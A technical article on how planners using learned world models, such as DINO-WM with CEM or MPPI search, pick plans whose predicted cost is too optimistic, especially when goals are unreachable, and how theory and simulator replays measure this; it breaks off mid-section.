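# How planners exploit world-model errors when a goal is out of reach

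## How a planner uses a learned model to reach a goal

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Robots and simulated agents can use one to plan. A search procedure proposes many sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and the machine carries out the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to a goal. Much of the method's appeal is that the same model can serve many goals without further training. But the search relies only on predictions, so where the model is wrong, a sequence can score well and then turn out badly when carried out. Researchers call choosing such a sequence model exploitation, a term that implies no intent. Goals that the machine cannot reach are a particular worry because no accurately predicted sequence scores well, so a wrongly predicted one can more easily score best.

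*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem on a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor is a single vessel in which gases combine into a liquid product. Three valves control it, one on each of two feeds and one on an outlet stream. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals, at which the plant shuts down. Conventional feedback controllers, which adjust each valve according to present and accumulated deviation from a target, can do this, though slowly.

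The researchers collected training data by running those conventional controllers towards randomly chosen settings for about half a million time steps. They trained a small recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to predict the plant's ten measurements one step ahead. They used this model to plan 300 steps, or 30 hours of operation. The optimiser started with the valve settings the conventional controllers would have chosen and made 10,000 rounds of small adjustments to bring the predicted production, pressure and gas composition closer to their targets.

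The optimised valve signals jumped abruptly. When the researchers applied them to the simulated plant, its behaviour diverged from the prediction and the pressure exceeded its limit.

The target was within reach. With an added penalty on unfamiliar trajectories, the same optimiser brought the plant there in about ten hours, so a planner can exploit model errors even when its goal is reachable. The plan also ran "open loop", meaning that all 300 steps were carried out without observing the plant again, whereas most planners do observe it again. Because this was one plan on one simulated plant, it shows that the failure can happen, even with three controls and plenty of data, but not how often.

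### The planning loop

Most recent planners of this kind work from camera images. A typical one is DINO-WM (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which has two parts. An encoder turns an image into a latent state, a vector that summarises the scene. A predictor takes the most recent latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. Zhou and colleagues used an existing image network, DINOv2, as the encoder and trained only the predictor, on recordings such as 2,000 random trajectories of a ball in a maze. Training used no goals and reduced the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next image.

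A goal enters only when the machine has to act, and it enters as a picture. The planner then works as follows.

1. Encode the current camera image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Propose a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$.
3. Feed $z_0$ and $a_0$ to the predictor to get $\hat z_1$, feed $\hat z_1$ and $a_1$ back in to get $\hat z_2$, and continue to $\hat z_T$. This chain of predictions is a rollout, and its length $T$ is the rollout horizon.
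4. Score the sequence by the squared distance between the predicted end state and the goal, $C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$. Lower is better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many sequences, using the scores to propose better ones.
6. Execute the first few actions of the resulting plan, take a new image and start again.

From its second step onwards, the predictor takes its own output as input, so an early error carries into every later prediction. Step 6 is the usual protection against this. Planning several steps ahead, executing only the beginning and then planning again from a fresh observation is called model-predictive control (MPC). In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the ball reached its goal in 80% of mazes when the planner executed a whole plan without replanning, and in 98% when it replanned. Replanning also raised success from 74% to 96% in a task with two rooms and a door, but only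 from 86% to 90% in pushing a T-shaped block into place.

Planners differ in how many actions they execute before observing the result and replanning. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), the robot replans at every control step. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026), the planners execute all 25 actions of a plan first. Replanning can correct for a bad prediction only after the system has acted on it, so executing more actions without new observations leaves more time for a bad plan to do damage.

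The score in step 4 is also narrow. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that such a planner ranks its candidates by latent distance alone. Unless a designer adds other terms, the score ignores how suddenly an arm moves, how hard it pushes and what it hits on the way, so a sequence scores well if it ends near the goal.

### How the search finds a plan

A plan is a long list of numbers. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, Sommer and Schilling plan five blocks of five actions, and each action has five components, so the planner must choose 125 numbers. No planner can try every combination, so most use one of two sampling methods.

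The cross-entropy method (CEM), usually credited to Rubinstein (1999), keeps a bell-shaped distribution over each number in the plan. These distributions start wide and centred on zero. The method draws a batch of complete action sequences, rolls each one out in the world model and keeps the few that score best, called the elites. It then sets the centre and width of each distribution to the mean and spread of the elites, and draws again. Over successive rounds, the samples usually concentrate in a shrinking region around the sequences that have scored well.

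Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied two published planners. One was DINO-WM, whose released settings are 300 samples a round, 10 elites and 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts for one plan. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) uses the same number of samples and rounds with 30 elites, which at a horizon of five steps requires 45,000 single-step predictions for each decision. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* uses a much smaller search, mostly with 100 samples, 10 elites and three rounds, and a warm start so that the search does not begin from scratch at each decision. Planning can be slow. Zhou and colleagues needed 53 seconds for a plan with 100 samples and 10 rounds on one graphics processor.

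These CEM planners execute the mean of the final elites, but Zhang and Li point out that the search never scores that mean. Even if every elite has a good predicted cost, the predicted cost of the plan the robot carries out is unknown unless someone computes it afterwards.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) discards nothing outright. It starts from a current plan, adds random perturbations to get $N$ variants, and rolls each out to get a cost $L_n$. The new plan is a weighted average of the variants. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) gives the weights as

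$$w_n = \frac{\exp\left(-(L_n - L_{\min})/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp\left(-(L_m - L_{\min})/\lambda\right)}$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest cost in the batch and $\lambda$, the temperature, sets how strongly the average favours cheap variants. Sommer and Schilling use a temperature of 0.5, again with 300 samples and 30 rounds. At that temperature a variant that costs 0.5 more than the cheapest gets about 37% of its weight, and one that costs 5 more gets about one part in 22,000. With a high temperature the result is close to a plain average. With a low one, as the account in *MP-MPPI* (2026) has it, the method comes close to picking the single cheapest variant, and the new plan then depends heavily on whether the model predicted that one variant correctly.

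A planner can also use gradient descent instead of sampling. Because the world model is a neural network, a computer can calculate how the cost would change with each number in the plan, then adjust all the numbers in the direction that lowers it, as in the reactor demonstration. For DINO-WM, this worked much worse than CEM. When Zhou and colleagues executed whole plans without feedback, plain gradient descent reached the goal in 22% of mazes and CEM in 80%.

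### Predicted and realised cost

The planner minimises the predicted cost, which is the distance between the goal and the end state that the model predicts for a plan. The realised cost is the distance between the goal and the state that the machine actually reaches by executing the plan. Optimism is the realised cost minus the predicted cost. If the model predicts that a plan will end 0.2 from the goal and the machine ends up 3.0 away, the optimism is 2.8. A negative value means that the plan ended closer to the goal than predicted.

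To measure optimism, researchers execute the plan, encode the final image and compare the result with the model's prediction. Zhang and Li instead judge outcomes by a "true cost" taken from the simulator, which is the physical distance used in the task's success test divided by the threshold for passing. A true cost below 1 means success. True cost does not depend on the encoder, but subtracting a latent distance from it does not give a meaningful number.

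A planner exploits its model when it chooses a plan because the model's error makes that plan look better than it is. Positive optimism alone doesn't show that the error changed the choice, since a plan can also fall short of its prediction because a wheel slips or somebody bumps the table. Sommer and Schilling found a clear case of exploitation in the cube task. When the robot's gripper missed the cube, one of their world models predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. A planner that relies on such a model has no basis for choosing a real grasp over a near miss.

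A planner can fail in its search or in its scoring. In a search failure, the planner never tried a good plan that would have had a lower cost than the one it chose, and more samples might have helped. In a scoring failure, a bad plan had a lower cost than a good one. Model exploitation and a poorly chosen distance can both cause scoring failures. Sommer and Schilling proved that perfect predictions do not guarantee a sensible distance. If the latent space is stretched along some direction and the encoder and predictor are adjusted to match, every prediction stays exactly right, but for almost any two goals some stretch will reverse which one counts as nearer. In their two-room task, a spot just across the wall is close in the picture but a long detour away through the door, so a planner may drive into the wall even if it predicted everything correctly.

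*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal definition, stated for policies, which are rules that choose an action in each state. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ for the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

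Exploitability depends only on how the model ranks policies, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable, however large the error. The definition does not cover whether a particular planner will find a pair of policies that the model misranks, which matters more for the safety of people near a robot.

Researchers described this problem before it was called model exploitation. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) fitted a model to 50 data points from a simulated cart balancing a pole, then computed the best way to move the cart on the assumption that the model was correct. The cart arrived safely from 12 units away but crashed from farther out, because the best path under the model strayed far from the data. *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) called this misplaced trust "model bias" and observed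 that a model with no measure of its own uncertainty makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from its data, with full confidence. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which the real game does not allow. With the model's randomness turned nearly off, agents survived for 2,086 time steps on average in the model and 193 in the game, where random play lasted 210. At that setting the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so this often-remembered gap reflects a broken model more than a trick the agent discovered. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used the term "model exploitation" and reported that short rollouts starting from real states, together with a group of separately trained models,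 prevented it in its experiments. All four works used a model to prepare a policy in advance. The reactor demonstration, which optimised one particular plan, is closer to what the planners described above do at every decision.

### Goals out of reach

A goal can be "unreachable" in several senses, and a planner's prospects depend on which one applies. A useful measure is Sommer and Schilling's distance from a state to a goal, defined as the fewest actions needed to get from one to the other, or infinity if no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

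A goal may be reachable but lie beyond the rollout horizon. For example, someone who can think only one minute ahead cannot form a plan that ends at a shop ten minutes away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* sets up this case by giving a planner with five-step rollouts a target 20 steps further along a demonstration. An accurate model can still help, since some short plans bring the machine nearer to the goal than others, although the nearest point may be a dead end.

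A goal may be physically impossible to achieve with any number of actions, such as putting a jar on a shelf too high for the arm to reach. The goal image can still be a real photograph, because a person could have put the jar there, and the encoder turns that image into an ordinary latent state.

The planner may also receive a goal latent state that no real observation produces. For example, averaging the latent states of two goal images can give a vector that corresponds to no scene. In that case, the number of actions needed to reach the goal is undefined.

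In each of these cases the squared latent distance stays finite, so the search always returns a lowest-cost plan. The basic loop has no step that would report the goal as out of reach. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a cost of 1 for a plan that would cost 5 when executed. If another plan reaches the goal at a predicted and realised cost of 0.1, the search selects that plan and the error does no harm. If the goal is out of reach and the best accurately predicted plan costs 4, the search selects the wrongly predicted plan.

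This argument for expecting trouble from unreachable goals holds only if the model makes such an error on at least one of the plans that the search samples. If the model is accurate on all of those plans, the machine should go as near to the goal as it can and stay there.

### Erratic and unsafe actions

An erratic action is an abrupt, extreme or inconsistent command that brings no progress towards the goal. The definition requires a lack of progress because an abrupt command can be correct, such as a hard stop in front of an obstacle. For example, a robot arm behaves erratically if it swings left, replans, swings right and ends where it began.

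An action is unsafe if it breaks a stated limit, such as one on collision, force or workspace. Unsafe actions can't be counted unless limits are stated. The reactor plan was unsafe because it broke the pressure limit. An arm can twitch erratically in empty space without being unsafe, but pressing smoothly into a table becomes unsafe once the arm exceeds its permitted force.

Both kinds of action can occur without model exploitation. Boney and colleagues note that two plans may each be reasonable while the plans in between are very bad, as with stepping off on the left foot or the right. CEM can produce one of these bad plans when it averages its elites. If half of them pass a post on the left and half on the right, the mean can go straight into the post, even though the model predicted every elite correctly. An observer would see the robot hit the post for no apparent reason, and could rule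 out model error only by comparing the predicted and realised outcomes of those elites.

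## Theory: why the best-scoring plan is often overrated

A planner that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost from many candidates tends to pick one whose cost the model has underestimated. This would happen even if the model's errors were random and as likely to be too high as too low, because underestimated plans are more likely to have the lowest predicted cost. Theory can explain this bias, bound the loss from a bad choice and show why an unreachable goal makes a bad choice more likely. It cannot predict how often real planners exploit their models, because that depends on each model's errors. It also cannot establish whether an exploited error is dangerous, because the results below concern only distance to a goal or total reward, and a collision may not affect either.

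### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis. It shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the selection itself causes it. In the paper's illustration, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85.

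A planner wants low costs, so for a planner it is the minimum that comes out too low. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, worked this out for world models. They write the predicted cost of plan $i$ as $c_i = r_i + \epsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the realised cost and $\epsilon_i$ is the model's error. Suppose that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the realised costs. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the lowest realised cost and $\hat\imath$ the plan the planner chooses. The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, so $c_{\hat\imath} \le c_{i^*}$, and $c_{i^*}$ equals $r_{i^*}$ on average. The chosen plan also can't do better in reality than the best plan. Therefore

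$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\hat\imath}] \le r_{i^*} \le \mathbb{E}[r_{\hat\imath}].$$

So on average the chosen plan's optimism is zero or positive. This part of the argument holds even if the errors of different plans are correlated.

Estimating the size of the optimism requires stronger assumptions. If all $N$ candidates have the same realised cost, and their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected optimism is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This gives $3.4\sigma$ for 300 candidates, the size of one round in DINO-WM's released settings, and $4.3\sigma$ for the 9,000 candidates of all 30 rounds. The formula overestimates at these sizes, where the exact averages are about $2.9\sigma$ and $3.8\sigma$. The optimism grows slowly with $N$, increasing by less than one $\sigma$ between 300 and 9,000 candidates.

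CEM breaks most of these assumptions. After the first round, it draws new samples near those that scored well, so the candidates aren't fixed in advance and their errors aren't independent. Nearly identical plans have nearly identical errors, so 9,000 samples may amount to far fewer independent draws, which would lower the optimism. But the search also moves towards low predicted costs and can reach a region where the model's errors are much larger, which would raise the optimism. Many CEM planners also execute the mean of the elites instead of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. Jia and colleagues state that none of their conditions holds for CEM as people run it, and they treat the formula as a source of hypotheses. Replaying plans in a simulator measures optimism directly, and running larger searches shows how it grows with search size.

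An error that all candidates share does not affect which plan the planner chooses, so $\sigma$ describes only the part of the error that varies from plan to plan. A planner can therefore choose well even when its model has a large prediction error. When Jia and colleagues executed batches of candidate plans on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the shared part made up about half of the squared error on one set and 64% on the other.

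### A limit on the cost of a bad choice

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, proved a bound that needs no assumptions about how the errors are distributed. Let $D(u)$ be the realised cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ its predicted cost. The planner chooses $\hat u$, which has the lowest predicted cost, while $u^*$ has the lowest realised cost. Let $g$ be the largest gap between predicted and realised cost on any candidate, in either direction. Then

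$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le 2g.$$

The proof takes three steps. The realised cost of the chosen plan exceeds its predicted cost by at most $g$. Its predicted cost is no higher than that of $u^*$, or the planner would have chosen $u^*$. And the predicted cost of $u^*$ exceeds its realised cost by at most $g$. In symbols,

$$D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g \le \hat D(u^*) + g \le D(u^*) + 2g.$$

The factor is two because the model can both overestimate the cost of a good plan and underestimate the cost of a bad one. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 2, another has a true cost of 4, and the model predicts 3 for both. Each prediction is off by 1. Because the predictions tie, the planner may choose the worse plan, whose true cost is 2 higher. That difference is twice the largest prediction error, so no smaller factor would work.

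The bound covers only the candidates the planner compares. If the search never tried a good plan, the bound doesn't limit how much better that plan would have been. The bound also doesn't apply to a CEM planner that executes the mean of its elites, unless the planner scores that mean too and it scores best of all the candidates.

You et al. conclude that making predicted and realised costs agree is the sole objective for control. This claim is stronger than the bound supports, because a small $g$ guarantees a choice close to the best candidate, but a large $g$ does not imply a bad one. For example, if a model adds 10 to every cost, the bound allows a loss of up to 20, but the planner loses nothing because the order of the plans is unchanged. The harm comes from errors that change this order, as in the formal definition of exploitability given earlier.

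### Holes in the predicted cost

You and colleagues call a plan a "hole" if the model ranks it ahead of the truly best plan although its realised cost is far higher. They measure the depth of holes by the largest underestimate on any candidate, and refine their bound to

$$D(\hat u) - D(u^*) \le \bigl[\hat D(u^*) - D(u^*)\bigr] + \max_u \bigl[D(u) - \hat D(u)\bigr]_+ .$$

The first bracket is how much the model overestimates the cost of the best plan. The second term is the hole depth, where the plus sign sets negative values to zero.

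They also argue that only underestimates do harm and that overestimates merely make a planner cautious. Their inequality contradicts this, because the first bracket is an overestimate. Suppose the best plan costs 1 but the model predicts 5, and a mediocre plan costs 4 and the model predicts 4. The planner picks the mediocre plan, which costs 3 more than the best one, even though the model underestimated neither. This is a scoring failure without model exploitation, because the model predicted the chosen plan's cost correctly.

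Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on recordings held back from training. A low average still allows large errors in states that the recordings rarely contain. Suppose one recorded state in 10,000 lies in a region where the squared error is 100, and the model is perfect everywhere else. The average squared error is then 0.01, but if all of a planner's candidate plans lead into that region, the planner faces a squared error of 100. More generally, if the planner visits no state more than $w$ times as often as the recordings do, the model's average squared error on the planner's states is at most $w$ times its average on the recordings. If the planner visits states that the recordings don't contain, no finite $w$ exists, and a model with zero error on every recording may be wrong by any amount in those states.

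Search makes the planner more likely to end up where the model's error makes a plan look better than it is. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes how an optimiser keeps returning to action sequences for which this error lowers the predicted cost. The optimiser can then find actions with a lower predicted cost than the recorded ones while moving away from the training data.

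Average prediction error could correlate strongly with success even without a guarantee, because a model with lower error on recordings might usually also be better just outside them. You and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from the missing guarantee that the correlation must go to zero.

#### Does a linear predictor have holes?

You et al. also claim that a linear predictor, which computes the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and the action plus a constant, has no holes. Their proof shows that its predicted cost forms a bowl with one lowest point. But they define a hole by comparing predicted with realised costs, and the plan with the lowest predicted cost can differ from the one with the lowest realised cost.

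For example, suppose a cart starts at position 0 on a track, its goal is at position 3, and its only action $u$ is the distance to drive. The recordings contain only values of $u$ between 0 and 1, and in all of them the cart moved by exactly $u$, so a linear model that predicts a move of $u$ fits the data perfectly. But at any command above 2, the wheels spin and the cart stays where it is. The model predicts that $u = 3$ reaches the goal, so the planner chooses it and the cart ends 3 away. With $u = 2$, the cart would have ended only 1 away. The model is linear and fits its data exactly, which is all that the proof requires, yet it ranks the wrong plan first. The claim does hold if the real system is also linear and the recordings vary enough to determine it, because the model is then right everywhere.

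They built artificial systems to check formulas derived for a linear predictor, and the results fit this reading. The planner lost nothing if the system was linear or if the planner's actions kept the system within the region that the data covered. When the actions led outside that region, the average loss was 0.61 for a mildly nonlinear system and 11.9 for a more strongly nonlinear one. The theoretical upper limits on the loss were 20.5 and 564, respectively, so they held but were too loose to indicate the actual loss.

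#### Prediction error and success in trained models

You et al. then trained image-based world models on two familiar simulated tasks, navigating between two rooms and pushing a T-shaped block. For each task, they trained models to predict either a single step or several in a row, with three random seeds per method, which gave 12 models in total. They ran a CEM planner on each model with 300 samples, 50 elites and a horizon of five.

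The three single-step models for block pushing had similar prediction errors on held-back recordings, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was only 0.024. The rank correlation was 0.62 between success and a score that measures how well predicted rollouts match real ones on states the planner can reach. Within one training run, the saved version with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 90% of episodes, while the version from one epoch earlier succeeded in 98%.

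This is thin evidence that average error is a poor guide to success. With 12 models, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6. The better score also had no practical use yet, because choosing models by it did no better than choosing them by success. One result goes against the theory, which implies that multi-step training should leave success unchanged. On block pushing, multi-step models had a higher average success rate than single-step models (91.3% against 84.7%), although one weak single-step model accounts for part of the difference. You et al. did not directly measure errors outside the recorded data, which would have required running the alternative actions in the simulator, so the experiments leave open whether holes caused the failures.

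### Why an unreachable goal makes errors matter more

As argued in the previous section, a wrongly predicted plan wins more easily when no accurately predicted plan scores well. This is because plans are scored by their predicted distance to the goal, which cannot be negative. If a plan that reaches the goal is predicted correctly, its distance is about zero, so an error in another plan's prediction can at worst produce a near tie. If the best accurately predicted plan instead ends at a distance $d$ from the goal, an error only has to bring another plan's predicted distance below $d$ for that plan to win.

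In this invented example, a planner compares two plans for an arm whose goal is out of reach. Someone then moves the goal within reach, and the planner gains a third option. For simplicity, the first two plans keep the same scores.

| Plan | Realised cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest approach | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wild swing | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Real solution, available only if the goal is reachable | 0.3 | 0.3 |

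Without the real solution, the planner chooses the wild swing because its predicted cost of 3.1 is lower than the nearest approach's 4.0. The swing's actual cost is 9.0, which is 5.0 worse than the nearest approach and 5.9 more than the model predicted. This last gap is the optimism. When the real solution is available, the planner chooses it and the arm reaches the goal. The model had to underestimate the swing's cost by more than 5.0 for the planner to prefer it to the nearest approach, and would have to underestimate it by more than 8.7 for the planner to prefer it to the real solution.

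Smith and Winkler (2007) show a similar effect in their *Correction to* the original article, which recalculates the expected disappointment for three options whose true values lie increasingly far apart. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when the separation is one standard deviation of the noise, and 0.07 when it is three. Over the same range, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 98%. The original article gave 0.22 for a separation of one, so disappointment falls more slowly than they first reported. A plan that truly reaches its goal is often much better than the rest. When no plan can reach the goal, the leading candidates may all end about equally far from it, which is closer to the case of equally good options, where expected disappointment is greatest.

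Jia and colleagues formalise a related point. Suppose that a known solution has a realised cost of zero and that every other candidate costs at least $\Delta$. The model will rank another candidate above the solution only if it underestimates that candidate's cost, relative to the solution's, by at least $\Delta$. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with 9,000 candidates a $\Delta$ of about $10\sigma$ is enough to keep the chance of any such misranking below 5%. As before, the calculation assumes that the set of candidates does not depend on the errors, which is not true of CEM.

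The direction of an error matters as well as its size. Let $z$ be the real end state of a plan, $z_g$ the goal, and $z + e$ the end state that the model predicts. The predicted cost is

$$\lVert z + e - z_g \rVert^2 = \lVert z - z_g \rVert^2 + 2\,e \cdot (z - z_g) + \lVert e \rVert^2 .$$

If a plan reaches the goal exactly, $z = z_g$ and only the last term remains, so an error can only make a real solution look worse. For any other plan, an error lowers the predicted cost only if it points towards the goal strongly enough to outweigh the last term. Latent states often have hundreds of components or more, so a random error is usually almost perpendicular to the direction of the goal and makes the plan look worse. Random noise would therefore seldom make a wild swing look good. Systematic errors are a bigger concern. When Sommer and Schilling's model wrongly predicted that a missed cube would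 stick to the arm, for instance, the predicted cube moved towards the goal whenever the arm did.

This reasoning applies to every kind of unreachable goal described earlier, because each leaves some distance $d$ that no plan within the rollout horizon can close. It can also apply to a reachable goal if the search never samples a solution, because the planner then compares a wrongly predicted plan only with the best accurately predicted plan it sampled.

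The argument applies to gentle plans as well as extreme ones. The model could overrate a slow, gentle movement that achieves nothing. Extreme actions are more likely to be overrated if they are rare in the training data, because the model has then had little chance to learn what they do.

### When a model must misrank something

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that exploitability, as defined earlier, is nearly unavoidable over large sets of policies. The theorem applies to sets that contain an open subset, meaning that the set includes at least one policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly, in any combination, without the policy leaving the set. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all earn the same total reward in one of the two.

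The idea of the proof is to compare how total reward changes with the policy in reality and under the model. If the two rewards rise fastest in different directions at some policy, a small change to the policy can raise one and lower the other, so the model misranks the policies before and after the change. To avoid this, both rewards must rise fastest in the same direction throughout the open subset. But total reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, this agreement in a small region extends everywhere. The model would then rank all policies correctly.

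The theorem still holds if we consider only good policies, meaning all those within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. However, the two misranked policies may be almost identical, with only a tiny difference between their totals. The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that compares a few hundred sampled action sequences, because a finite list contains no open subset. A wrong model can rank such a list correctly. In one example from the paper, every possible model ranks three policies in the same order, because one always collects the reward, one never does and the third sometimes does.

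To set small disagreements aside, the paper introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies such that reality favours one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the planner in effect looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The model's error $\delta$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that reality and the model give to any set of next states. It runs from 0 to 1, and the worst state and action determine it. The paper proves that a model is not $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

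$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this "safe horizon" is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. The total reward over 11 steps is at most 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of the maximum. Reducing the error to a tenth extends the safe horizon to only about 33 steps.

The proof builds on an earlier result, the simulation lemma, which limits how far the real and predicted totals of a single policy can lie apart. With an effective horizon $h$, the limit is

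$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta},$$

which is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$ in the example. If a model misranked two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions, its errors on the two would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one would exceed $\varepsilon$. That cannot happen while $B$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The paper also gives a two-state example that becomes exploitable as soon as the horizon exceeds $H$, so nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions.

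But the formula is of little use for the planners in the previous section. DINO-WM's predictor outputs a single next latent state rather than a probability distribution. If reality is deterministic too, the total variation distance is 0 when the predicted and true next states are identical and 1 when they differ at all. A predictor that misplaces a cube by a tenth of a millimetre in one situation therefore has an error of 1, the same as one that omits the cube altogether. The safe horizon is then $1 + \varepsilon$, or two steps at a tolerance of 1. A useful guarantee for such models would have to take into account how far off a prediction is.

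The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions and a policy that has access to the full state. They therefore don't cover continuous states, such as joint angles and latent vectors, or camera images in which one object hides another. The paper leaves these cases for future work.

### What replanning can and cannot correct

All the results so far concern a single choice, but a planner that uses MPC chooses again every few steps, each time from a real observation. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* measured the benefit with rollouts of 30 steps. The planner succeeded in 36% of episodes when it saw only the first image and then planned from its own predictions, and in 52% when it received a fresh observation after every control step. With short rollouts, according to the paper, the planner still has to compare a short imagined path with a distant target, even with fresh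 images.

A new image does not correct the model either. *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) points out that the usual cost depends only on the current latent state and the goal. A planner that returns to an earlier state therefore makes the same choice again, because it keeps no record that the choice failed. The paper describes planning and acting together as a map $z_{t+1} = \Phi(z_t)$, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If the map sends some region back into itself and the goal lies outside, a robot in that region never leaves. *TAMPC* (2020) had defined traps in a similar way for robots whose real behaviour differs from their model, and observed that escaping one requires changing the model, the cost or the controller.

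*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* adds that a larger search can help in shallow traps but leaves the map unchanged. Strictly, the map stays unchanged only if the search already finds the lowest predicted cost. CEM samples at random, so it may choose different plans in the same state, and a planner with a warm start carries over part of its last plan. Either effect could free a robot by luck, but neither gives the planner information about its earlier mistake.

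The hypothetical arm from the table could get stuck in two ways. First, the model's error might vanish once the wild swing is under way. The model would then predict that the swing leads nowhere, and the planner would turn the arm back to its nearest approach to the goal, where the swing would again look like the better plan. The arm would go back and forth indefinitely, which is erratic behaviour by the definition used here. Second, the model might wrongly predict that a fixed object will give way if the arm pushes it. The scene would look the same after each push, so the planner would choose to push again. This movement is steady, but it becomes unsafe if the force exceeds the arm's limit.

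A robot can also get stuck when its model is right. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) constructs a control problem in which the planner never moves, even though every prediction is exact and every search finds the lowest-cost plan. Any short movement would increase the latent distance to the goal, so staying put scores best. When the planner instead aims at a series of nearby waypoints along a feasible route, it reaches the goal.

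*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found something similar in the two-room task, where replacing the learned predictor with an exact one made the planner slightly less successful. With goals at an offset of 25 steps, the planner with exact predictions failed on 16 pairs of start and goal because it stopped at points from which any advance would first have increased the latent distance. With the learned predictor, the planner solved 11 of those 16. The paper tentatively suggests that the predictor's errors made a step towards the goal score better than standing still.

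## Simulator replays: how often the chosen plan does worse than predicted

Theory cannot predict how often planners exploit their models' errors, so researchers measure it in simulators. A simulator can save the exact state in which a planner made a decision. Researchers run the chosen plan from that state and compare the result with the model's prediction. They can then restore the state and run plans the planner scored but did not choose. This is barely practical with a physical robot, because someone would have to put every joint and object back exactly where it was.

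A success rate gives much less information than a replay. Suppose a planner fails on 40 of 100 tasks. The success rate is the same whether the model predicted success on all 40, which suggests exploitation, or correctly predicted that every plan it scored would fall short, which suggests a problem with the search. Replays can also help show whether the problem is the predictions or the latent distance. If the distance ranks real end states well but predicted ones badly, the predictions are at fault. If it ranks real end states badly too, more accurate predictions may not help.

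### The known-solution test

Jia and colleagues published the most detailed replays in November 2026, alongside the theory described in the previous section. They built most of their tasks from short stretches of recorded demonstrations, usually 30 steps long. For each of these tasks, they started the simulator in the stretch's first state and used its last image as the goal. The recorded actions are therefore a known solution, and the planner can look far enough ahead to find it.

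When the planner fails such a task, its own model can score the known solution. Let $c(a)$ be the predicted cost of plan $a$, $\bar a$ the known solution and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of candidates that the search scored. The failure counts as a search failure if

$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} c(a),$$

because the known solution would then have beaten everything the search tried. Otherwise it counts as a scoring failure, because at least one candidate scored as well as a plan that works.

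Jia and colleagues first applied the test to 64 development tasks on PushT, the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, with DINO-WM as the world model. A task counted as solved only if both the block and the disc that pushes it ended near their goal positions. The planner failed 20 tasks. In 17 of them, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates recorded from rounds 1, 15 and 30 of the search. In one task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, compared with 0.33 for the best recorded candidate.

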